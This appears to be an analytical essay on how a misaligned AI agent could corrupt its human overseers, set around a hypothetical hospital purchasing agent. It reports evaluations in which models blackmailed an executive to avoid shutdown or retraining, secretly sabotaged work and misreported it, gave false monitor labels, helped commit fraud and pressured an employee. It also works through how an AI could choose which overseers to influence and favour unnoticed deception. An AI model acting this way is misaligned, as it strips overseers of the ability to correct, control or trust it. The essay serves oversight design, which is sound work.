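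The federal arrangement is voluntary. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that would give the government early access to the most capable models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order creates no mandatory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to set up the framework. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count after consulting other officials, and developers can then offer access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Models qualify based on how capable they are at cyber operations, so the framework isn't designed to find out whether they resist correction.

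The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents make this division harder to apply and may delay intervention. They also criticize the Act's heavy reliance on standards that industry helps to write, and doubt that governments are paying for enough technical expertise. In their view, occasional checks don't equip a regulator to oversee an agent or step in when necessary.

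Many people and offices have a role in these arrangements, but few of them can watch a model at work and stop it. The California and New York laws don't require an official to approve a model before release. State offices learn about incidents mainly from developers, although the public can report them too. Developers' reporting deadlines only start once they know something about an incident. An AI that hid what it was doing from its developer's safety staff would also hide it from most of the offices above them.

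State offices could also lose their role through ordinary politics. Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign by June 2026 that the administration had sued a state. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covered a privacy group's case against federal interference.

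### The arithmetic of an oversight chain

How easily an AI could get around a chain of overseers depends on how many of them it needs. Suppose there are five, and each has a probability of 0.1 of giving way to whatever the AI tries, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured this.)

An AI might have five overseers, each with an independent 10% chance of giving way. If any one of them can approve what the AI wants, the chance that it succeeds is 1 - 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If any one of them can stop it, all five must give way, and the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If three of the five must approve, the chance is about 0.9%. The overseers are equally corruptible in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the approval rule. Similarly, a company becomes easier to corrupt with each manager it allows to approve payments alone, but harder with each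 signature it requires.

The AI also risks approaching an overseer who refuses and reports the attempt. If each person it approaches has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure after approaching three people is 1 - 0.7³, or about 66%.

The 41% looks too high once the two risks are combined. Suppose the AI needs just one of the five overseers and approaches them one at a time. Each gives way with probability 0.1, reports the attempt with probability 0.3, and otherwise refuses quietly. The attempt ends as soon as someone gives way or reports it. The AI then succeeds about 23% of the time, somebody reports it first about 69% of the time, and all five refuse quietly in the remaining 8%. Reporting therefore nearly halves the AI's chance of success, even though each overseer is still as likely to give way when approached.

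This gives the AI a reason to prefer methods that overseers don't notice. Overseers know when the AI bribes or threatens them, but usually not when it deceives them. If the chance of a report fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the AI would succeed about 37% of the time.

All these figures apply only if each overseer gives way independently of the others. But several overseers may read the same summaries, rely on the same monitor or fear the same boss. The table below keeps each overseer's total chance of giving way at 10% and changes only how much of that risk they share. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance that something makes all five give way together, and the rest of each overseer's risk is independent.

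| Overseers' weaknesses | AI needs any one | AI needs three | AI needs all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Half shared | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared weaknesses help the defenders when the AI needs only one corrupt overseer, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. But they make the AI far more likely to succeed when it needs every overseer. With half the risk shared, the chance that all five fail rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20. The chance of exposure also falls, from 66% to 30%, if the three people in the earlier example would either all report the attempt or all keep quiet.

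The safety team, auditor and state offices that oversee a frontier model are probably much closer to the middle row than the top one, because much of what they know comes from the same developer. Adding a sixth office that reads the same reports would help little. An overseer with a separate source of information, even a fairly weak one, could help much more.

### Coups and popular revolts

People who want to overthrow a government face a similar choice of targets. A popular revolt has to bring large numbers of people into the open, where the police can see them. In a coup, a small group uses the parts of the state it already controls against the rest. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach sums up the main concerns of the strategist Edward Luttwak's classic account, *Coup d'État*, as secrecy, speed, intelligence, accuracy and tactical skill.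 According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and did 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is mainly a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Officers want to avoid both a civil war and ending up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they think the others will join. Many of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their own politics had little to do with it. Plotters with only a few battalions can therefore hold off an army by convincing everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according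 to a review in Australian Outlook. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, partly because they have more control over what other officers hear.

This suggests that the most valuable overseer for an AI to influence might be the one whose word the others accept. If the head of a safety team tells the auditor that an alarm was a software fault, the auditor may not look further, and the regulator may then rely on the auditor's report. The AI would have influenced one person but stopped all three from checking, which is another way overseers' failures can become correlated.

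The comparison with coups also counts against the AI. About half of coups fail, even though the plotters have guns, rank and long-standing friends in key positions, so a coup can require far fewer resources than a revolution and still not be worth the risk.

Orbach also thinks Singh's conclusions go too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and some coups outside his sample were decided by ideology or civilians. In Japan in 1936, more than a thousand rebel soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and undecided officers were starting to favor them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody with influence could go on supporting it. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded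 the tanks.

In both cases the plotters failed to control someone others would believe or obey. An oversight chain needs people like that too. If nurses can write directly to the auditor about bad gloves, a manager who has given in to the agent can't hide the problem alone.

### Regulatory capture

Unlike coup plotters, a purchasing agent with a compliant manager might never have to show itself. In that respect its case is more like *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in 1971. An industry gains a lot from favourable rules, so it works hard to get them, while each member of the public loses too little to take much interest. The regulator keeps its office, budget and legal powers, and the industry benefits from all of them.

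The history of SB 53 shows how industry pressure can shape the rules for AI overseers, though it doesn't prove regulatory capture. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts only if it leads to death or injury.

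Legislators may have had good reasons for each change, and the AI developer Anthropic supported the bill. The federal order also changed before it was signed. A draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). New York's new office will charge its running costs to the large developers it oversees. Regulators in other industries are often funded this way, and it saves taxpayers money, but it makes the office financially dependent on a few companies.

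No AI had to cause these changes, but a misaligned system would still benefit from a missing audit. Stigler's argument may also apply on a small scale to the purchasing agent. The agent has a lot to gain from a lenient manager and can work toward that every day, while each patient loses only slightly from worse gloves and may never find out why.

### AI-enabled coups, where the plotters are people

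Forethought, a research organisation, considers a different danger, in which people use AI to seize control of a state. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Forethought assumes that the AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, which is a much stronger assumption than the cost argument requires.

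Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought worries most that AI could remove this check. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Or the head of an AI company might have its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to later ones until some of them were running military equipment. A few people might also keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. In each case the plotters need far fewer human accomplices, so far fewer people could report them.

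One of the study's scenarios combines a coordination game with a shared weakness. Most of an army takes strategic advice from the same AI system, and a group of officers hacks it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. In another scenario, a single company's AI has designed most of the army's autonomous weapons, so they share the same flaws. An attacker who finds a few of those flaws can take over much of the force, so a thousand of these weapons might be no harder to hack than one.

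These coups are misuse of AI rather than rebellion by it, but one could lead to the other. Forethought notes that plotters might use AI systems that only appear to be on their side. The coup might then succeed at first, only for the AI systems to take power from the plotters later. Such systems wouldn't need to corrupt any overseers if one of them was already removing the others to gain power.

Forethought's proposed defences mostly spread authority. It recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy AI from several independent providers so that they are less likely to all fail together, and that outside auditors with access to a model's internals and training data check it for secret loyalties. It also suggests requiring several people to approve the riskiest research, so that an attacker would need several people instead of one. Forethought admits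 that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but it expects them to deter people who would seize power only if the opportunity came without effort.

### Replacement, suspicion and the limits of an office

The argument so far assumes that an AI has to secure an overseer's cooperation only once, but overseers retire, change jobs and get fired. Suppose each of five compliant overseers independently has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all five are still there is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, after one year and about 11% after two. The AI would have to start again with each newcomer and risk being reported each time. An AI that needs only one manager has an 80% chance of keeping that manager for a year. Turnover is therefore a bigger problem for schemes that need a long chain of overseers to stay corrupt, and it gives organisations a reason to rotate people in sensitive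 posts.

A suspicious event can also bring in overseers whom the AI had no reason to consider. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, which reported the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged within a week that its agents were responsible. Even if an agent had secured the silence of all its overseers, the company it attacked could still have caught it. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties cited that incident and others at Anthropic and Meta in a letter asking Congress to regulate the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations of incidents. Their letter shows how quickly the number of interested people can grow.

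That makes conspicuous methods riskier than they first appear. It offers less protection against hidden ones, since the attorneys general could react only to what they had heard about. The victim of the Hugging Face attack had its own security staff and a reason to go public, but a hospital whose gloves slowly get worse may not realise that it is a victim.

The most basic objection is that an office gives its holder power only while other people cooperate. Forethought uses the example of a supreme court that baselessly claims the powers of the legislature and the government. The court has the legal authority to interpret the constitution, but the army would be unlikely to support it. Similarly, an AI that controlled the head of a regulator couldn't use that person to keep the police guarding its data centre forever. Staff would ask questions, a court would probably intervene, and a minister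 could appoint someone else. Anyone who expects an AI to gain control of a country through a few corrupted officials has to explain why everyone below them would keep obeying.

The purchasing agent needs much less obedience than that. When its manager approves a $30,000 order for pumps, the bank pays and the supplier ships, because it looks like any other order. When the manager marks an alarm as resolved, nobody is surprised. If the agent tried to use the same manager to buy the hospital a data centre, the finance department would question the order. An AI can use a compliant overseer's authority as long as the overseer's decisions look normal, and such decisions could probably keep it running for a long time.

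## Blackmail and threats against overseers

An AI agent could blackmail an overseer, using a secret to control an official decision. Suppose the hospital group plans to retrain its purchasing agent, and the purchasing manager has the final say. The agent finds a misaddressed email in the shared mailbox revealing that the manager is having an affair with a supplier's sales representative. It threatens to tell the hospital's director about the affair unless the manager cancels the retraining. The off switch and the monitor still work, but the manager now has a personal reason not to use the switch or act on the monitor's reports.

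### When a threat works

Suppose cancelling the retraining would mean a loss of 20 for the manager, counting the worse gloves, the guilt and the risk of trouble with the auditor. Exposure would mean a loss of 100, and the manager thinks a refusal has a 0.3 chance of leading to it. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so yielding looks better. On this simple account, a threat works when the loss from complying is less than the chance of exposure times the loss from exposure. If the chance were only 0.1, the expected loss from refusing would be 10, and the manager would do better to refuse.

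This assumes that complying keeps the affair secret, which it may not. If the affair still had a 0.15 chance of coming out, the expected loss from complying would be 20 + 0.15 × 100 = 35, more than the expected loss from refusing. The manager therefore needs to estimate how much complying would reduce the chance of exposure.

The manager must also expect more demands, because the agent will still know about the affair. Suppose meeting each demand means a loss of 20 and has an even chance of bringing another. Complying now and refusing next time would have an expected loss of 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35, and complying every time would have an expected loss of 40. Both are worse than the loss of 30 from refusing at the start. With these numbers, refusing at once is best whenever the chance of another demand is above one in three.

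Complying also gives the agent something new to expose. The hospital would probably treat cancelling a retraining to hide an affair as more serious than the affair itself. If exposure would now mean a loss of 200, refusing the second demand carries an expected loss of 60, so the agent can ask for far more than before. A manager who foresees this has a stronger reason to refuse the first demand. One who complies without foreseeing it may find each later demand harder to refuse.

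The agent's threat may not be believable. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts a threat as extortion only if carrying it out would leave the blackmailer worse off than not doing so. By this criterion, an agent that reports a manager's misconduct because hospital policy requires it is not committing blackmail. The criterion also gives a blackmail victim reason to doubt that the blackmailer will follow through. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture on diplomacy, argued that threats between states are also usually costly or irrational to carry out, so the other side has reason to doubt them.

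The purchasing agent's threat is even weaker if the manager can prevent the exposure by switching the agent off before it sends anything. If that works nine times out of ten, the chance of exposure falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and the expected loss from refusing falls from 30 to 3. A human blackmailer is usually still around after the victim refuses, but the agent may not be, because its threat gives the manager a strong reason to switch it off.

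Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more believable. The threatener can make a binding commitment, put up something to forfeit, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational. To bind itself, the agent would have to arrange for the exposure to go ahead without further action on its part, and the monitor might notice the preparations. Creating uncertainty may be easier for an AI, because the manager probably has little idea how such a system would behave after a refusal and may have read that AI models blackmail people in tests.

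*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyses a blackmailer who can't commit either to carrying out the threat or to staying quiet after payment. If exposing the secret would harm the blackmailer, the threat fails. If exposure would benefit the blackmailer, the result depends on whether the two interact for a fixed number of rounds. If they do, the victim pays nothing and the blackmailer reveals the secret. If there is no fixed end, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the prospect of more keeps the blackmailer quiet.

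An AI agent due to be replaced on Friday should have less leverage over its manager, because it can only make threats until then. But if it blackmails the manager into cancelling the replacement, the manager may be giving in to its demands for years.

### The 2025 blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would make such threats by running 16 models from several companies through simulated office scenarios (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, in which each model managed a fictional company's email. In most versions, the model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It found messages showing that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it, and others showing that he was having an affair.

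Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers had designed the scenario to produce this result. Nolan quotes them as saying they forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm". In some versions, colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so polite persuasion looked hopeless. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, said it took hundreds of attempts to find prompts that made Claude resort to blackmail. The same prompts worked unchanged on other companies' models, so the result is unlikely to have come from a quirk of one model.

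Salib reports that no model blackmailed anyone in comparison runs with no threat of replacement. Some models still blackmailed Kyle when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would share all their aims, so a conflict of goals wasn't necessary. In a separate scenario, all 16 models leaked company secrets, at rates from 4% to 100%, to serve a goal that the company had abandoned. Nobody planned to shut them down, so leaking didn't require a threat to the model.

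These tests measured how often models made threats, not whether the threats would have worked. Kyle might have refused, or moved the wipe forward to 4 p.m. Some models gave up their leverage by revealing the affair. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Lynch as saying that Claude sometimes told Kyle's wife directly, and that Gemini sent the emails to the whole company. After that, a model could no longer offer Kyle silence in exchange for canceling the wipe, though it might still have been trying to get him fired before 5 p.m.

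The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the companies have replaced all these models with more capable ones. There is also a detailed account of how the behavior changed in Claude.

### How Anthropic trained the behavior away

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Some other part of training might have caused it as an unexpected side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, which the model filled with habits from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

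Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The blackmail scenario gave the model an email account and a deadline. The researchers think it took this for the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It probably learned those expectations from science fiction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes the researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

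A related test about sabotaging cancer research supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so playing a different character can't fully explain the misbehavior.

The researchers then tried several changes to training. The first four rows below give Claude Sonnet 4's average across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers blackmail alone. A *token* is a piece of text about the length of a short word.

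| Training material | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10,000 examples of declining similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the model's values and ethics | 22% | 3% |
| More examples of that kind (85 million tokens) | 22% | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 22% | 1% or less |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

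The first change lowered the average only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed an AI turning down a temptation very like the ones in the tests. Examples with better reasoning lowered it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples that explain why an action is right than from examples that show only the action.

The advice examples are the most impressive result because they look so unlike the tests. In them, a person, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or dodging oversight, and the AI helps that person think it through. These examples did as well as the largest set of imitation tests with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's published account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. This step was crucial, and when the researchers left it out,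 the misbehavior rate was 19%.

In the last row, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on about 12,000 stories they had generated, in which AI characters set boundaries, handled criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding them cut blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on the documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

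Models that behaved better at the start of the later reinforcement learning stage stayed ahead throughout it. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises in this stage, the models' test scores improved somewhat faster, even though the exercises never required the tools.

### What a perfect score is worth

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has had a perfect score on these tests, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work. None has blackmailed anyone in the scenario where Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

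Haiku 4.5's score deserves the least weight, partly because it and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios built to resemble the tests. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training. Haiku 4.5 also often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the tests to show what it would do in a real crisis. Willison quotes the system card, the safety report that came with the model, in which the company declined to publish full results for this reason.

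Later models are better evidence because they improved without being trained for the test, but their pretraining data may have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for most experiments partly because both had finished pretraining before the scenario became public. There is no such guarantee for later models, and many newspapers have covered the scenario.

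Researchers can partly check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed the internal activity representing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being in a test. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, so most of the improvement seems real, at least for that model, but the 0% rate depended partly on the model recognising the test.

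Outside researchers have run into the same problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario on several models, which either refused outright or hit a length limit while still refusing. It concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios. Anthropic also admits that its methods can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

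### New failures in the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations by writing scenarios in which an AI agent works inside an organisation. They used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to play the other characters and feed the agent information. They tested 14 models from six developers. When a scenario produced a striking failure, they usually ran it 20 times on each of a dozen or so models and had another AI classify the results. They found four kinds of failure, none of which involved an agent blackmailing someone to save itself.

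In the first, an agent secretly undermined work it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping a fictional research team remove certain concepts from a model, which it believed would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent. When the team overruled its objection, it disabled the procedure and reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Several other models interfered too, but nearly always told the team.

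In the second, agents helped a user commit fraud. A founder closing down his company wanted to hide from its investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some other runs, agents instead warned the victims from the founder's laptop without permission.

The third failure is the most worrying for an oversight chain that relies on AI monitors. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions, in transcripts where it had plainly refused on ethical grounds. The prompt warned that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt instead said that the false label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. Under the original warning, stricter definitions cut the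 rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a label at all. The transcripts all showed Claude refusing for reasons that Claude models tend to share, so we can't tell from them whether other companies' models are more honest judges in general.

In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5 used a person to get around a restriction. It was working as an agent in a fictional version of Anthropic and found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. Management rejected its concerns, and the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, kept telling her what was at stake, and helped her write a message to researchers elsewhere. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to do anything. No single message was a threat, but together they put a lot of pressure on someone who had said she could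 lose her career.

Another case involved actual blackmail, but by a human. A user wanted a fellow board member's vote and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. Gemini found a restricted personnel file about an undisclosed relationship and drafted a veiled threat, which it praised as "entirely deniable". The purchasing agent's developer therefore has to worry about blackmail both by the agent and by people using it, since a supplier with access to the agent could ask it for the manager's secrets. Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

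The rates in this study are rough. The researchers kept adjusting scenarios until particular models failed, so a model with a low rate may just have received less of their attention. Twenty runs can also miss misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of showing no failures in 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion made little visible difference.

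### Were the models only playing a part?

The blogger nostalgebraist called the 2025 research "deeply, offensively unserious", according to thezvi. One complaint was that the scenario was too artificial for the models to take at face value. Another was that the company in the story behaved so suspiciously that an AI might have good reason to resist. On this view, the AI's behavior followed from the story the researchers had written.

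After criticizing the scenario, Nostalgebraist rewrote it to make it more realistic and the replacement less sinister. Claude Opus 4 still very often schemed to preserve itself. Nostalgebraist found this surprising, and much more alarming than the original results.

One line of the instructions, about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, does seem to have mattered a lot in nostalgebraist's version. Lynch said the behavior persisted without it in the original tests. Both could be true, since the scenarios were different. Companies often write careless instructions, so it isn't very reassuring if a single line can have this effect.

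Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company wouldn't want Claude to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario. The tests were meant to show that a model could fail in this way despite training to be helpful, honest and harmless. *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly argues that such tests show that a behavior exists and under what conditions, without estimating how often it happens in ordinary use. That seems right, but it also means that the 96% doesn't predict how likely the hospital's purchasing agent is to blackmail someone.

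There is decent evidence that the role a model is given affects how often it blackmails. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a role in its instructions before running the blackmail test. The role of a "principal" cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. In a version where the secret was a bribe instead of an affair, the combined role of principal and mother cut it from 36% to 8%. Together with the experiment on Claude's name, this suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on the character it takes itself to be.

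But Claude blackmailed Kyle more often when it thought the scenario was real, which suggests that it wasn't merely going along with an obvious fiction. When the researchers asked it to decide whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it decided that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it decided it was a test. This is only a correlation, since whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more tempting. Still, the later experiment on Sonnet 4.5 directly changed the model's awareness of being tested and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

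The Next Web points out that Kyle receives the same message whether the AI wants to survive or is imitating a machine that does, so role-play doesn't make the behavior harmless. If the AI is role-playing, blackmail could still be rarer in real offices, where fewer situations resemble the start of a thriller. There is little evidence on this. Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of blackmail in real use, but agents in 2025 had little opportunity for it. Lynch noted that many agents could read email but not send it, or needed a person to approve their actions.

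### Blackmail as a human habit

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that blackmail by AI should not be treated as an anomaly. They start from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with each other in four basic ways: by sharing, by rank, by taking equal turns, and by price. Blackmail combines rank and price, because the blackmailer uses power over the victim to sell silence. They place it at the far end of a range that includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and argue that a model that learns from human writing learns the whole range.

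Most human writing describes people getting along, so models are usually cooperative. Sornette and colleagues argue that later training makes models more cooperative but doesn't remove the other behavior they learned from that writing. A model that is under threat, has few options and knows a damaging secret may therefore do what people in its training text often did in that position. Sornette and colleagues conclude that guardrails are worth having but will always be fragile under pressure.

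*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because both sides prefer a deal to the worst outcome. But the two differ in other ways, which a model could presumably also learn. Human writing is full of condemnations of blackmail, and the 2025 models could explain why blackmail was wrong before they committed it.

This explanation is broader than Anthropic's, which attributes the habit to stories about AI in particular. The effect of the AI's name fits Anthropic's explanation better, since a habit learned from people in general shouldn't depend much on whether the AI is called Claude. The success of the wholesome stories doesn't show which explanation is right, because good examples might suppress a habit from either source. If Sornette and colleagues are right, the habit should return under new kinds of pressure.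 The 7% rate for Sonnet 4.5 and the failures found in 2026 are consistent with that, though some of those failures looked more like misplaced conscience than coercion.

### Defences against threats

An organisation can protect its overseers before it knows where the behavior comes from. The hospital group could start by denying the agent access to private correspondence, because the agent can't threaten to reveal secrets it doesn't know. The monitor could hold any outgoing message that mentions a staff member's private life, and switching the agent off could automatically block its unsent mail. In the earlier example, reliably blocking the mail this way reduced the expected loss from refusing from 30 to 3.

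A threatened manager also needs someone to tell. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) models an organisation with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The employer rewards the supervisor for reporting secret deals with the worker, which tempts the supervisor to extort money from an innocent worker by threatening a false report. Felli and Hortala-Vallve prove that the employer can prevent this blackmail by letting the worker report the threat and by choosing the rewards carefully. In the hospital, the supervisor is the victim rather than the blackmailer, but a threat still has little force if the victim can report it without suffering much for it.

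Unlike the worker in the model, who has done nothing wrong, the manager has something to hide, so reporting the threat may cause part of the harm that the agent is threatening. Suppose the manager would lose 20 by complying, 30 by refusing and 5 by telling a confidential officer. Telling the officer is then the best option. But if the officer would have to inform the director, the manager might lose 60 by reporting, and would keep quiet. The officer should therefore need to know only that the agent made a threat, not what the secret is. The manager must also be able to report by a route that the agent can't read, which rules out the purchasing department's mailbox.

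Amnesty makes reporting even less risky for the manager. It should cover concessions the manager has already made, since the agent can use each one as new leverage. A manager who ignored two alarms last month is much harder to blackmail over them if they can safely admit it. Criminal justice offers precedents. Felli and Hortala-Vallve mention both the Italian *pentiti*, mafia members who informed on their organisations in return for protection and shorter sentences, and research on leniency for members of price-fixing cartels who confess.

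If the agent is threatening to reveal that the manager has been stealing from the hospital, a full amnesty would reward theft, so a reduced penalty may be the most the hospital can offer. A careless manager might also invent a threat to excuse ignoring alarms, so the hospital should keep records of the agent's messages that neither the manager nor the agent can alter.

Paying people to report may help. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards significantly increased reporting of wrongdoing. The prospect of being judged by others could either increase or decrease reporting. The wrongdoing in the experiment was a firm profiting at the public's expense. Shame may be a bigger obstacle for a blackmailed manager, who would have to admit that someone had a hold over them.

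The hospital should also make sure that no manager can meet the agent's demand alone. In the 2025 scenario, the plan depended on Kyle being able to cancel the wipe. The hospital could let any one of three people switch the agent off but require all three to cancel a retraining. A threat against one of them would then gain the agent very little. The threatened manager could also hand the decision to a colleague without explaining why. Three busy people will sometimes be slow to cancel a mistaken retraining, but a week of unnecessary retraining would presumably do little harm.

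## Bribery and favours for overseers

A manager with no secrets may still want something the hospital's purchasing agent can provide. The agent pays the suppliers, so it could overpay a company owned by the manager's brother. It could write the manager's reports, or pass on what it has read in the shared mailbox about next year's job cuts. If it cuts the department's costs every quarter, the director may promote the manager, who will then be reluctant to withdraw the agent. A whole company can be in the same position. If a developer earns most of its income from one model, its executives have a reason to accept the most reassuring explanation of an alarm about it.

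Money is probably the riskiest thing to offer, because payments leave records that auditors can check, while helpful work looks like a good agent doing its job. A human briber usually has to give something up, but the purchasing agent would give up little either way, since it would overpay the brother with the hospital's money and could write a report in a few minutes.

### Bribes and reasons not to look

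In an explicit bribe, both sides know what the payment is for. But a manager can also become lenient without any agreement. Suppose the agent saves the company enough money to earn the manager a bonus of $15,000 a year. The agent never mentions the monitor's alarms, but the manager spends less time on them each month, because an investigation could only put the bonus at risk.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport findings from paying a supervisor to stop monitoring. A deal to stop monitoring seems harder to prove, since a manager who never opened a file has no finding to conceal. The paper shows that an employer can ignore deals to stop monitoring if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This result offers the hospital group little reassurance, because its manager would have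 to read thousands of messages.

A lenient manager doesn't prove that the agent is rebelling. If the agent buys well and its manager grows careless, the agent has done nothing against its overseers. It would be rebelling if it sought savings to raise the manager's bonus so that the manager wouldn't act on alarms. An auditor would see the same savings in both cases.

### How much pay keeps an official honest

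An employer can discourage bribery by paying officials so well that they are afraid to lose their jobs. Becker and Stigler (1974) give the classic analysis in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, and Olken's *Corruption Lecture* summarizes the argument.

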